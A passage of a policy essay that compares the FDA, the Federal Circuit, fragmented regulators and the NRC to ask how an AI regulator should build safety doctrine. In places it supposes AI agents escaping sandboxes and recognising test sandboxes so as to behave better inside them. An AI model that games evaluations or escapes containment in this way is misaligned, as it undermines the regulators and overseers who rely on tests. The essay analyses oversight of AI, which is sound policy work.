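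But good test results from the AI Office wouldn't settle whether a police force can use a model. Relins and Birks argue that findings about a general-purpose model in one use transfer poorly to another, partly because most uses have no agreed standard of success. They cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed automatic tests was often unfit for use. If they are right, a central body could find a model too dangerous for anyone to release, but it could rarely declare the model safe for a particular job. This also weakens the case for pooling incidents, at least when their causes are specific to one use.

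Many cases involve both kinds of risk. Setting a sensible rule for AI rail inspection, for example, takes both a rail engineer and a machine learning specialist. The engineer might reason that daily photographs make a miss rate of one in 500 harmless, because a crack missed today can be caught tomorrow. The specialist would warn that tomorrow's photograph will look much like today's, so the model will probably miss the same crack again.

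### How drug officials defined a good trial

People who want AI developers to seek approval before release often call for an "FDA for algorithms", referring to the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies cannot sell a new medicine in the US until the FDA approves it, and the agency's rules on drug trials are a good example of how a specialist centre makes doctrine.

From 1938 until 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. It could also freely send qualified investigators drugs labeled as experimental, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Then thalidomide, a drug that women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in Europe and Australia. An FDA officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to let it onto the American market. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist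 who wrote a history of the agency, told the Harvard Gazette that her refusal was the most vivid event in building the FDA's reputation.

In October 1962 Congress required "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective. It defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and left the FDA to work out what made an investigation adequate or well controlled.

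FDA officials developed a system of drug trials in three phases. Typically, researchers first give the drug to a few people to find a safe dose, then look for signs of benefit in a larger group of patients, and finally compare it with a placebo or another treatment in many more. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter cites the three phases as an example of "conceptual power", meaning the agency's ability to shape the vocabulary and methods of medicine. Countries around the world copied the system. In *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, a review of Carpenter's book, a former FDA official writes that conceptual power was the idea that resonated most with the reviewer.

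The FDA also had to judge whether the drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked, and about 4,000 of them were still on sale. Its staff were fully occupied with new applications, so in 1966 it turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six physicians, with each panel covering one field of treatment. The panels examined about 16,500 claims that companies had made for these drugs. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the panels found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence and that only 434 drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. The review combined both kinds of expertise, since heart specialists could judge heart drugs while the FDA could see how weak the evidence was across the whole market.

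In September 1969 the FDA published a regulation that described, for the first time, the evidence it would accept. A federal court struck it down because the agency hadn't invited comments. The FDA published a similar draft in February 1970, considered the comments and issued the final version in May. A company now had to show that its study had:

- a clear statement of its objectives;
- suitable patients, in comparable groups that the investigators had formed in a way that limited bias;
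- an explanation of how the investigators observed and recorded results, and how they limited bias in themselves and the patients;
- a comparison with a control, using one of four recognised methods;
- a summary of how they analysed the data.

In October 1970, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware upheld this version in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*. The drug companies' trade association had largely accepted the criteria as sound science for new drugs. It objected mainly to rigid rules and to the use of the criteria against drugs already on the market, many of which were backed by testimonials and doctors' impressions. The judge replied that the criteria were minimal, that a study could meet all of them and still be bad, and that officials could waive some where they didn't fit.

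In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the FDA could deny a hearing to a company that had no study meeting the criteria on its face. Hynson, the company in that case, had first defended a drug for premature labour with a list of publications, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It still won a hearing, because a majority of the justices thought the evidence it had submitted was enough for one. The Court also let the FDA settle the status of a drug and all its copies in a single proceeding, so officials wouldn't have to fight each manufacturer separately.

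The FDA took almost eight years to turn the statute into a valid definition of good evidence, and another three to get the Supreme Court's approval. The definition was still in use in 2006, when the FDA's *Guidance for industry* on patients' own reports of their health referred companies to the agency's regulation on adequate and well-controlled studies.

*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) questions whether the doctrine was accurate. It argues that the 1962 reforms also entrenched animal testing, a poor response to thalidomide because the drug doesn't cause birth defects in the offspring of rats and mice. If this is right, the system that spread controlled trials also kept a weak test in use for decades.

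### How far the medicines comparison holds

Expertise explains only part of the FDA's success. When the drugmaker Hynson first applied, FDA officials told it that its studies weren't controlled well enough to support its claims. They still had to let the application take effect in 1953 because the law then allowed them to consider only safety, and they needed a new mandate before they could demand better evidence.

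*Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007) puts more weight on the FDA's veto. The agency has fewer resources than most, but companies can't reach the world's largest medicines market without its approval. Companies and researchers therefore adjust their plans to what they think officials will accept, and sometimes abandon a promising drug before the agency has refused it. The British AI Security Institute has specialists but no veto, so developers have much less reason to plan around its views.

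The FDA wasn't a dedicated regulator in the sense used here either. Its drug officials worked in a Bureau of Drugs, within an agency that also regulated food and cosmetics and was itself part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Their history is good evidence for having a specialist unit that can say no and for giving it access to outside experts, but it offers little support for the claim that the unit must be a separate body.

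In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, examined how well the FDA's model would carry over to AI. One difficulty it found is that AI companies are harder to identify than drug companies. A law covering every company that builds AI for its own use would include the supermarket chain Walmart, and many other companies adapt models that someone else built.

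AI also has no single checkpoint that every product must pass before it reaches customers. The US government certifies cloud services that hold federal data, but most AI products never need that certificate. A model's risks depend on where people deploy it, whereas a drug is labeled for particular uses. AI Now Institute also expects a new AI agency to face more trouble in court than the FDA did, since judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. It therefore advises legislators to give any such agency explicit authority to fill gaps in the statute.

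Requiring approval before sale wouldn't have stopped the breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, because both happened during internal tests. The FDA's control over experimental drugs is a closer comparison. British and American developers can still connect untested agents to the internet about as freely as drug companies once sent out experimental pills. A regulator with authority over internal tests could ask for a plan before a test begins, including how staff would notice an escape and stop the agent.

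Deciding what evidence is good enough will probably be harder for AI than it was for drugs. If a company claims its pill lowers blood pressure, investigators can compare patients who took the pill with patients who didn't. A developer that claims its model won't escape human control has to show that something rare won't happen in settings where nobody has tested the model, and the developer may release a new version a few months later. The FDA's criteria on bias and clear objectives would still be useful, but officials would need a substitute for the comparison group.

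## Consistency: one interpreter or several

Experts can still disagree about what evidence is good enough. Suppose a developer sells the same AI agent to hospitals, banks and railways, and each industry's regulator has to decide whether sandbox tests are enough to approve it. If the hospital regulator accepts the tests and the other two don't, the developer has to meet different standards for one product, and patients run a risk that bank customers don't. A single AI regulator would give one answer, and its officials would have to follow it in later cases or explain why not, whereas a bank regulator can usually ignore what a railway regulator decided.

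But if the single regulator makes a mistake, the mistake applies in every industry. Three regulators can answer the same legal question separately, and others can see which answer works best before adopting one, a process lawyers call percolation.

### Three regulators and one question

Suppose the question has a correct yes-or-no answer and each regulator finds it 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one regulator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

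| Regulators who are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.7³ | 34.3% |
| Two | 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 | 44.1% |
| One | 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² | 18.9% |
| None | 0.3³ | 2.7% |

The majority of the three regulators is right in 78% of cases, which is 8 percentage points better than any one regulator. All three agree in 37% of cases, and when they do, they are right about 93% of the time. When they split, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so a split is a useful warning that the question needs more work.

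The advantage shrinks if the regulators make the same mistakes, for example because all three rely on the same flawed test report from the developer. If they share every error, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time, no better than a single regulator. If they share their errors in half of all cases and err independently in the rest, the majority is right about 74% of the time.

Comparison also requires regulators to publish their decisions and reasons, and problems have to occur often enough to show which rule works better. Then somebody has to adopt the better rule for everyone. Otherwise, each regulator keeps its own answer, which is right 70% of the time, the same as a single regulator's. The rules also conflict in 63% of cases, so the public faces inconsistent rules without getting more accurate doctrine.

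The example assumes that each of the three regulators is as accurate as a single one would be. That's doubtful for AI, because so few people can test a frontier model. If dividing those people among three regulators reduced each one's accuracy to 60%, the majority would be right 65% of the time, compared with 70% for one well-staffed regulator.

### One court for every patent appeal

American patent law comes closest to a natural experiment on this question. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time. Before 1982, patent appeals usually went to regional federal appeals courts, which heard almost every kind of federal case. Each court could interpret the patent statute differently unless the Supreme Court settled the point. In 1982 Congress gave most patent appeals to a single new court, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

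*The Federal Circuit* (Dreyfuss, 1989) describes the large regional differences that Congress was responding to. Between 1945 and 1957, a patent owner was twice as likely to win in the Fifth Circuit, which included Texas, as in the Seventh, which includes Illinois, and almost four times as likely to win in the Seventh as in the Second, which includes New York. The Fifth Circuit upheld a patent on a plough that the Eighth Circuit later held invalid. Companies fought hard over where to hold a trial, and one dispute over moving a case from Texas to Illinois reached the Supreme Court. It was very hard to tell an inventor what a patent was worth without knowing where the lawsuit would take place.

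Dreyfuss read the new court's published patent decisions from its first five years and judged them on precision and accuracy. She used "precision" to mean how easily officials, lower courts and lawyers could apply the law and reach the same result, which is close to what consistency means here. She used "accuracy" to mean how well the law served the purposes of the patent statute, national competition policy, and the needs of researchers and technology users.

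She found improvements in both, particularly on obviousness. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Judges had found this hard to assess because many good inventions look obvious afterwards. The Federal Circuit told lower courts to consider outside evidence, such as whether the product had sold well, whether people had long wanted something like it, and whether competitors had paid for licences instead of challenging the patent. A product can also sell well because its maker dominates the market, so the court required evidence that the success came from the invention.

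The judges also seemed to understand how people invent things. Some regional courts had applied special tests to inventions that combined known elements. The Federal Circuit abandoned those tests because almost every invention combines known elements, including Edison's lightbulb, which he derived from the telegraph. The court also made it harder to attack a patent by piecing the invention together from several earlier documents, because the challenger now had to point to some teaching or suggestion that the pieces could go together.

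The court gave much weaker guidance on infringement and damages. Dreyfuss thought the most likely reason was that several judges had come from a court that reviewed the Patent Office's decisions on whether to grant patents, so they hadn't dealt with either subject before. A dedicated AI regulator might have a similar gap in experience. If it hired mostly people who test models, it would probably write good rules on testing fairly soon but take longer to work out how quickly developers must report a breach.

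### A mistake that lasted 25 years

In 1989 Dreyfuss treated the Federal Circuit's requirement of a teaching or suggestion as a sign of the court's insight. *In Search of Institutional Identity* (Dreyfuss 2008) used it to show how precision and accuracy can conflict. The requirement made decisions easier to predict because it stopped judges from using hindsight to assemble an invention. But people in a field seldom write down what everyone there already knows, so a challenger could fail to prove that a trivial combination was obvious because nobody had published it. The Supreme Court rejected this test in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007).

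The law professors Craig Nard and John Duffy blame the court's monopoly for problems like this. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, they argue that if one court hears every appeal, an unusual or badly argued first case can set the rule for all later ones. They say that several courts facing the question separately see more sides of it, and that the Supreme Court can tell from their disagreements which questions need its attention. Without such disagreements, the justices relied heavily on the Patent Office. Between 2000 and 2005 they asked the executive branch for advice on 91 petitions, and on 15 of those they wanted the Patent Office's view. Competing courts also give the justices several developed rules to choose from when they take a case.

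Nard and Duffy (2007), in *Rethinking Patent Law's Uniformity Principle*, suggest that the best number of courts is smaller than the earlier dozen but may be greater than one. The Cato Institute goes further and recommends considering a return to the old system, arguing that another court would probably have found a better test for obviousness and prompted the Supreme Court to act sooner.

That's plausible, but the old system had plenty of disagreements and the Supreme Court rarely settled them. Dreyfuss found that it seldom reviewed the regional courts' patent decisions, perhaps because it had too many cases and too little expertise. So the regional courts produced competing rules, but hardly anyone chose between them. This is why I wouldn't

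 expect the old system to have corrected the mistake much faster.

From about 2002 the Supreme Court began to intervene regularly. Gugliuzza (2012) recounts in *Rethinking Federal Circuit Jurisdiction* that it almost always replaced the Federal Circuit's fixed rule with a more flexible standard. The Supreme Court upheld all three patent decisions it reviewed in its 2010 term, but reversed the first it took the next term. The Federal Circuit's monopoly may not be the only reason it prefers fixed rules. More than half of its cases concern subjects other than patents, such as veterans' benefits and government contracts, and Gugliuzza suggests that constant work with detailed regulations encouraged this preference.

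The evidence on the court's overall performance is mixed. Dreyfuss cites research showing that its decisions on obviousness had become quite predictable, and that several other parts of patent law had become more settled, at least until 2002. But she also cites economists who argue that the law let too many people patent trivial improvements, which made it expensive for others to innovate. She thinks their evidence has weaknesses, since one study relied partly on anecdotes about commercially irrelevant patents, including one on a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

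Even the uniformity was incomplete. In a later essay, Gugliuzza notes that the court's judges still disagreed about basic questions, such as what is patentable and how to assess obviousness. A court could also uphold a patent that a Patent Office board later cancelled. He now favours abolishing the Federal Circuit, partly because he thinks its doctrine creates work for patent lawyers without making litigation cheaper or more predictable.

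Critics also argue that the court has guarded its own power by shaping rules on jurisdiction and procedure in ways that limit the influence of trial courts, state courts, regional appeals courts and the other branches of government. Its mission may encourage this, because judges whose job is to make the law uniform have a reason to see other interpreters as a problem.

### Generalist judges and the court's defenders

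Supporters of generalist judges argue more broadly that judges who work in one field can start to rely on jargon outsiders can't follow, and may forget how the field relates to the rest of the law. A generalist might decide whether a company is responsible for a supervisor's conduct, then who is responsible for a city's policing methods, and notice that the cases have something in common. Specialists also tend to take sides in their field's long-running quarrels. AI safety has such quarrels, for instance over how much weight to give the possibility that humans lose control of a model.

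Some of these supporters would let the losing party appeal to either the Federal Circuit or a regional court, as it already can in some trademark disputes. All appeals about the same patent would go to one court, so that two courts couldn't reach opposite results on it. Laser (2023) goes further and proposes returning all patent appeals from trial courts to the regional courts. Some supporters of generalists still see a good case for specialists at the first stage, where the facts are established, and a weaker one on appeal.

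In *The Federal Circuit*, Dreyfuss (2004) reports that patent practitioners generally considered the single appeals court a vast improvement. She argues that debate among its judges, together with more frequent Supreme Court review, had made up for the loss of percolation between courts. Different panels could try different approaches, but the court could learn from them only by tolerating some inconsistency.

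Other people can learn from those debates only if the judges publish reasons that count as precedent. Dreyfuss describes complaints that the Federal Circuit issued too many decisions that nobody could cite. In a study of experienced judges during the 1990s, those on the Federal Circuit signed an average of 11.55 opinions a year, compared with 26.28 across the federal appeals courts. The study didn't adjust for how complex the cases were, so it is only weak evidence that the court gave too little guidance.

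Judge Jay Plager and Lynne Pettigrew, whom Gugliuzza quotes, defended the court against Nard and Duffy's criticism by replying that its job isn't to decide how well the patent statute suits market conditions. Gugliuzza answers that the statute contains fairly little detail, so judges have discretion and should consider differences between industries when they exercise it.

### Where a court differs from a regulator

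A safety regulator couldn't use the judges' defence, because legislators would expect it to check whether its tests reduce harm and to change them if they don't. It could also collect incident reports, run its own experiments and propose a new rule without waiting for a lawsuit. A dedicated AI regulator should therefore be able to correct a bad test in much less than 25 years, though its officials might be reluctant to admit that their earlier approvals rested on weak evidence.

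A dedicated AI regulator would also control more of its field than the Federal Circuit does. Congress centralised patent appeals, but left trials to ordinary courts and the granting of patents to the Patent Office. An AI regulator might write the test, apply it and punish companies that fail it. Fewer outsiders could then notice a mistake, although a disappointed applicant could still go to court.

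Letting different bodies try different rules is also more dangerous in AI safety than in patent law. A worse patent rule mostly costs somebody money, while a worse rule for isolating AI agents may let an agent damage a hospital's computers. That makes percolation less attractive for severe risks, even when it would eventually produce a better rule.

### What divided regulation costs companies

The patent evidence concerns the quality of doctrine. The best American evidence on the drawbacks of having several regulators is *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova 2022), a working paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in revised form in 2025. Fragmentation here means that several federal agencies deal with the same topic.

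The researchers started with the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules, proposals and notices, from 1994 to 2019. They used software that groups words that often appear together, and sorted the text into 100 topics. For each topic and year, they calculated the share of the words that each agency had written. They then squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from 1:

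Fragmentation of a topic = 1 − Σ(agency's share)²

The score is 0 if one agency writes everything on a topic. If one agency writes 75% and another writes 25%, the score is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or about 0.38. Nuclear materials and aviation safety inspections scored between 0.34 and 0.38, among the lowest of all topics, while freedom of information scored about 0.95.

They scored each company by averaging the topic scores, weighted by the share of its annual report that dealt with each topic. For example, a company that devotes 60% of its report to a topic with a score of 0.4 and 40% to one with a score of 0.9 gets 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.6. They then looked at how each company did in the year after its score changed, compared with others in the same industry, controlling for its size and the amount of regulation it faced.

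Companies did worse when their regulation became more fragmented. After a typical rise in the score (one standard deviation, or about 0.027), overhead costs increased by 3.8% of a standard deviation. The paper's figures imply that this is about 1% of a company's assets, or $10 million a year for a company with $1 billion in assets. Productivity fell by 3.2% of a standard deviation and return on assets by roughly 5%. The paper also reports that growth slowed by 4.2% for sales and 5.7% for assets. *Regulators and Gatekeepers*, a summary of the research from LeBow College of Business, suggests that these two figures are also fractions of a standard deviation, which would make them fairly small.

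Fragmentation also seemed to reduce competition. The same rise in the score was associated with about six fewer listed competitors for a company, compared with a median of 26. Kalmenovitz and colleagues wrote in a 2026 summary that small companies became more likely to leave their industries, probably because they have less revenue to cover the cost of dealing with several agencies.

The results suggest that having several regulators hurt companies on average, even though it could in theory let them look for the most lenient one, as banks sometimes have. Companies also spent less on lobbying when regulation was more fragmented, perhaps because they weren't sure which agency to lobby.

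The researchers asked whether the costs came from duplication, where agencies ask for the same thing twice, or from inconsistency, where they contradict each other. They reasoned that agencies seldom contradict each other in documents they write together. The link between fragmentation and overhead costs was about a fifth weaker for companies whose reports dealt mainly with jointly written topics. They conclude that inconsistency matters more than duplication. A reduction of a fifth seems rather weak support for that, but the comparison is rough because those companies also faced topics on which agencies wrote separately.

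The study didn't measure safety or effects on social welfare, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues warn against treating their results as conclusive evidence about whether regulation works. A rule that prevented a thousand injuries would appear in their data only through its effects on companies. The low scores for nuclear materials and aviation inspections therefore don't show that concentrated regulation is safer. The amount of text on aviation inspections fell sharply during the period, which the researchers connect with the Boeing disasters, so having one main regulator for a subject doesn't guarantee that it pays enough attention.

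### One model and many regulators

Inconsistent rules are likely to be expensive when regulators make different demands of the same model. Suppose one authority tells a developer to keep complete logs of an agent's actions for five years, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident, and another tells it to delete all personal data after 30 days. The developer can't fully obey both if the logs contain names and addresses. Training a separate model for each regulator would be expensive, so the developer will have to build extra controls or withdraw from some uses. A large developer can probably afford the lawyers and engineers, but a small one might not be able to.

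Different rules for different uses can be consistent. A hospital may need a person to approve everything an agent does, while a travel agency may need approval only for large purchases. A single rule for both would be more uniform but less accurate. The argument for a single interpreter is therefore strongest for risks that come from the model itself, such as its ability to escape from a sandbox.

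Those are also the risks on which early uniformity could do the most damage. Suppose a dedicated regulator decides in its first year that sandbox results are enough for approval if the developer has copied the agent's surroundings accurately. Developers build expensive sandboxes, auditors learn to inspect them, and new applicants cite earlier approvals. Then researchers discover that newer agents can recognise even very accurate sandboxes and behave better inside them. Every approval rests on a bad test that many people have a stake in keeping.

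Several regulators might avoid this if one of them had insisted on supervised trials outside the sandbox. But their errors probably wouldn't be independent, because they would rely on the same developers' reports and on advice from the same small group of specialists. Also, if three regulators shared the 40 serious incidents a year from the earlier example, each would see about 13, too few to show reliably that one regulator's rule worked better than another's. Officials would learn almost nothing about catastrophic failures from comparing incidents, because such failures are so rare.

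A single regulator could keep some of the benefits of percolation. It could give its early tests an expiry date, so that officials would have to justify them again, or ask two teams to assess the same application separately. Regulators in other countries see many of the same models, so it could also learn from their interpretations if they published their reasons.

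## Safety alone or safety among other goals

Suppose a single AI regulator must decide whether a developer may give its agent open internet access. The officials want a three-month supervised trial, but the developer says it would rather launch abroad. If safety is the officials' only goal, they can ignore the threat and require the trial. If the law also requires them to promote the AI industry, they have to decide how much safety to give up to keep the developer. The reason they write down becomes part of the doctrine, and the next developer may then threaten to leave as well.

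### What officials can count

A second goal can also change how officials spend their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a mathematical model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

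In a simple version of the model, an official spends t₁ hours processing applications and t₂ hours looking for dangers that nobody has reported. The work costs the official C(t₁ + t₂) in effort, so only the total number of hours matters. The minister can count applications but can't count accidents that never happened, so pay depends on the first task alone:

Pay = salary + bonus × (t₁ + chance error)

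An official who moves an hour from looking for dangers to handling applications earns a bonus for no extra effort. An official who cared only about pay would therefore stop looking for dangers, however small the bonus was. Without the bonus, the same official has no reason to prefer either task and would lose nothing by dividing the week as the minister asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the work well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention.

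Few regulators pay a bonus for each application, but praise, promotions and budgets can have a similar effect. A ministry that promotes AI can announce new investment every quarter, while a regulator that stopped an agent from escaping usually can't prove that anything would have gone wrong. Staff with both goals will probably come to favour the one whose results they can count, even if nobody tells them to.

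The model also suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to a second. In government, this would support separating promotion from safety, although a model of individual workers may not fit whole agencies. Separation also leaves a similar problem inside the safety body, because approving something dangerous may make headlines, while refusing something harmless and useful rarely does.

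### Unclear priorities

Carrigan and Poole found confusion about priorities in agencies with several missions, which researchers call priority goal ambiguity. The former US immigration service, for example, had to remove people who were in the country illegally and also help farms bring in foreign workers, and its staff had low morale. Inconsistency is probably a more serious problem for safety doctrine than low morale. One official might treat a developer's threat to leave as decisive while a colleague ignores it.

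Managers can restore consistency by choosing one goal. The US Forest Service is supposed to protect soil and water as well as produce timber, but it traditionally put timber first and hired, trained and rotated its rangers accordingly. Rangers in scattered forests then made fairly consistent decisions, to the detriment of other goals the law required them to pursue. An AI regulator could be just as consistent while putting growth ahead of safety.

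Some evidence comes from ratings that White House budget officials gave almost every federal programme under President George W. Bush. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan used them to compare agencies. On average, agencies that combined regulation with other work, such as the tax service, were worse at achieving their goals than agencies that mainly regulated, such as the NRC, or agencies with no important regulatory work. In surveys, staff at the agencies with combined roles were more confused about how their jobs related to the agency's goals.

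Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. By that reasoning, a regulator that restrains AI developers in both banking and medicine has less of a problem than one that subsidises a developer and then decides whether its model is safe.

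The ratings are only weak evidence about safety doctrine, because they measured whether programmes had sound plans, good management and results that matched their stated goals. A programme could score well even if its test prevented few accidents. Legislators may also tend to give several goals to agencies whose subjects are already difficult.

Combining goals has advantages too. Carrigan and Poole point out that a regulator can treat costs and benefits as parts of the single goal of writing efficient rules. Officials can then give the same reason for requiring one safety measure and not another. Suppose a supervised trial costs £2 million and lowers the chance of a £500 million accident by one percentage point. Officials require it because it prevents £5 million of expected damage. They don't require a second £2 million trial that lowers the chance by only another hundredth of a percentage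 point, because it would prevent just £50,000 of expected damage.

Rules of this kind may also last longer, since companies have less reason to fight them and a new government has less reason to scrap them. This argument is plausible, but it requires officials to know roughly how likely an accident is, which they usually don't know for frontier models.

Coordination is another advantage of giving one agency several goals. In *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), Carrigan used a formal model to show that an agency with conflicting missions can do better than separate agencies when the tasks behind those missions depend on each other. Unclear priorities still do harm in the model, but splitting the missions between agencies can do more harm.

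### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

By the early 1970s, supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to split the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted reactors and also licensed them. Critics didn't trust it to judge an industry it was trying to build, particularly after public hearings revealed that some of its experts doubted the emergency cooling systems. Supporters hoped a separate regulator would be more credible and, after the 1973 oil embargo, that it would license plants faster. In 1974 Congress gave the commission's research and promotion to a new energy agency and its licensing and safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

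The NRC took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff and rules, and its most influential method also began before the split. In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. Until then, officials had mostly asked whether a plant could survive a fixed list of accidents, such as a sudden break in its largest cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which traces many possible chains of failures and estimates the probability of each.

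Suppose a small leak happens once in 100 years and each of two emergency pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of a leak with no working pump is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million a year. But if a single maintenance error disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, that error adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 a year, which is ten times the risk from independent failures. Officials would do more good by checking the maintenance than by requiring a third pump that the same crew maintains.

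Rasmussen's final report, in 1975, found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that the rules mainly addressed. The NRC made little use of this finding at first. Outside reviewers criticised the report for understating its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the report's summary. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

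President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It concluded that the NRC had been so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it neglected the safety of those already running. A valve had stuck open in a similar way at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the lesson hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The commission also found that traces of the old promotional attitude remained, and it warned that companies could mistake compliance with many detailed rules for safety.

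So more than four years with safety as its official goal had not been enough to change the NRC's habits. One explanation comes from the multitask model. Licence applications had identifiable applicants and dates, and companies complained if they waited too long, whereas nobody was waiting for an analysis of a valve in Ohio.

After the accident, the NRC relied more on probabilistic methods. In 1986 it adopted safety goals that compared reactors with the other risks people face. For a person living near a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. If other accidents kill five people in 10,000 each year, the limit is five in 10 million. The NRC set the same 0.1% limit for cancer deaths. The goals guided its staff and weren't binding licence conditions, but they explicitly defined how safe was safe enough.

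The backfit rule applied when the NRC required changes to plants it had already approved. Officials had to show that a new requirement would increase safety substantially and that the increase justified the cost. They couldn't consider cost if a plant needed the change to provide adequate protection. In 1987 a federal appeals court threw out an earlier version that left this distinction unclear, and the NRC reissued the rule the next year.

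A regulator whose only goal was safety had therefore made cost part of its doctrine for any protection beyond a minimum level. But the backfit rule mainly helped people who already had a plant or a permit to build one. It didn't make officials count what the public lost when a company gave up on a new reactor.

### Was the NRC too cautious?

Critics of the NRC argue that its officials keep asking for more evidence because the public blames the regulator for a meltdown, but not for the pollution from a coal plant that a reactor could have replaced. When Trump signed his nuclear orders in May 2025, the head of the power company Constellation complained that "we're answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

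Congress had already acted on this complaint. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026), the ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced licensing fees and offered prizes for new technology. The act also required the NRC to revise its mission statement, which is why the 2025 version refers to "enabling" nuclear technology.

Trump's order went much further. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) lists its main demands:

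- a complete rewrite of the NRC's regulations within 18 months;
- decisions on new reactors within 18 months, and on keeping existing plants running within 12;
- attention to economic and national security benefits as well as safety, health and the environment;
- new radiation limits to replace two long-standing principles.

One of those principles is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any extra dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The other requires companies to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Together they mean a company can seldom say it has done enough, because a lower dose always counts as safer. If the model exaggerates the danger of very small doses, the doctrine has made companies pay for unnecessary protection, but if it doesn't, the new limits could expose workers and people living nearby to avoidable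 risk.

As evidence of excessive caution, the order compared the 133 reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that have gone into commercial operation. This comparison doesn't isolate the NRC's effect, because some of the 133 authorisations came from the NRC itself and reactors became very expensive to build. NBC Los Angeles notes that existing plants, which already had licences, also struggled to compete with cheap natural gas, and a dozen reactors shut down.

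Both supporters and opponents of the order can use the multitask model. The order suggested that the NRC had an incentive to prolong its reviews because it charges applicants by the hour. A fixed deadline removes that incentive, but it also gives officials an easily measured target, while the quality of a safety review is very hard to measure.

A year after the order, the NRC had issued a construction permit for an advanced reactor in Wyoming, renewed 18 licences and finished a new set of licensing rules about 21 months early. But Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May 2026 that "very senior, most experienced folks" had left and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House wanted to cut nearly 200 more jobs.

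The doctrine itself changed in October, when the NRC issued a rule that lets companies reuse test data from the Energy and Defense Departments' reactor projects. Opponents feared that this would weaken independent review, partly because some of the data might be classified. The NRC replied that it would still evaluate every application itself, and added wording confirming that its safety standards hadn't changed.

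In November the NRC set strict deadlines for hearings in which people challenge a licence. It dropped a proposal to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Two weeks later it published a rule to narrow the work of its outside committee of reactor safety experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) says that the committee would no longer automatically examine licence renewals or review the NRC's safety research every three years. It would also lose its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman has spoken in favour of the change, which takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

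It is too early to tell whether any of this has made reactors less safe, because serious accidents are so rare that a worse doctrine could go unnoticed for decades. The loss of senior staff and routine outside review is still a reasonable cause for concern. The order also shows that separation lasts only as long as politicians want it to. The NRC still regulates a single technology, but it now has to consider the benefits of building reactors, much as its predecessor did.

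### Selling leases and policing rigs

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected revenue and oversaw offshore drilling. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered its break-up in May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 people and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that he thought the agency's missions conflicted.

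The agency's oversight had been poor. It accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the Gulf's mammals and didn't discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout, according to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010). Six years before the article appeared, a consultant had warned that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, but the agency required no changes.

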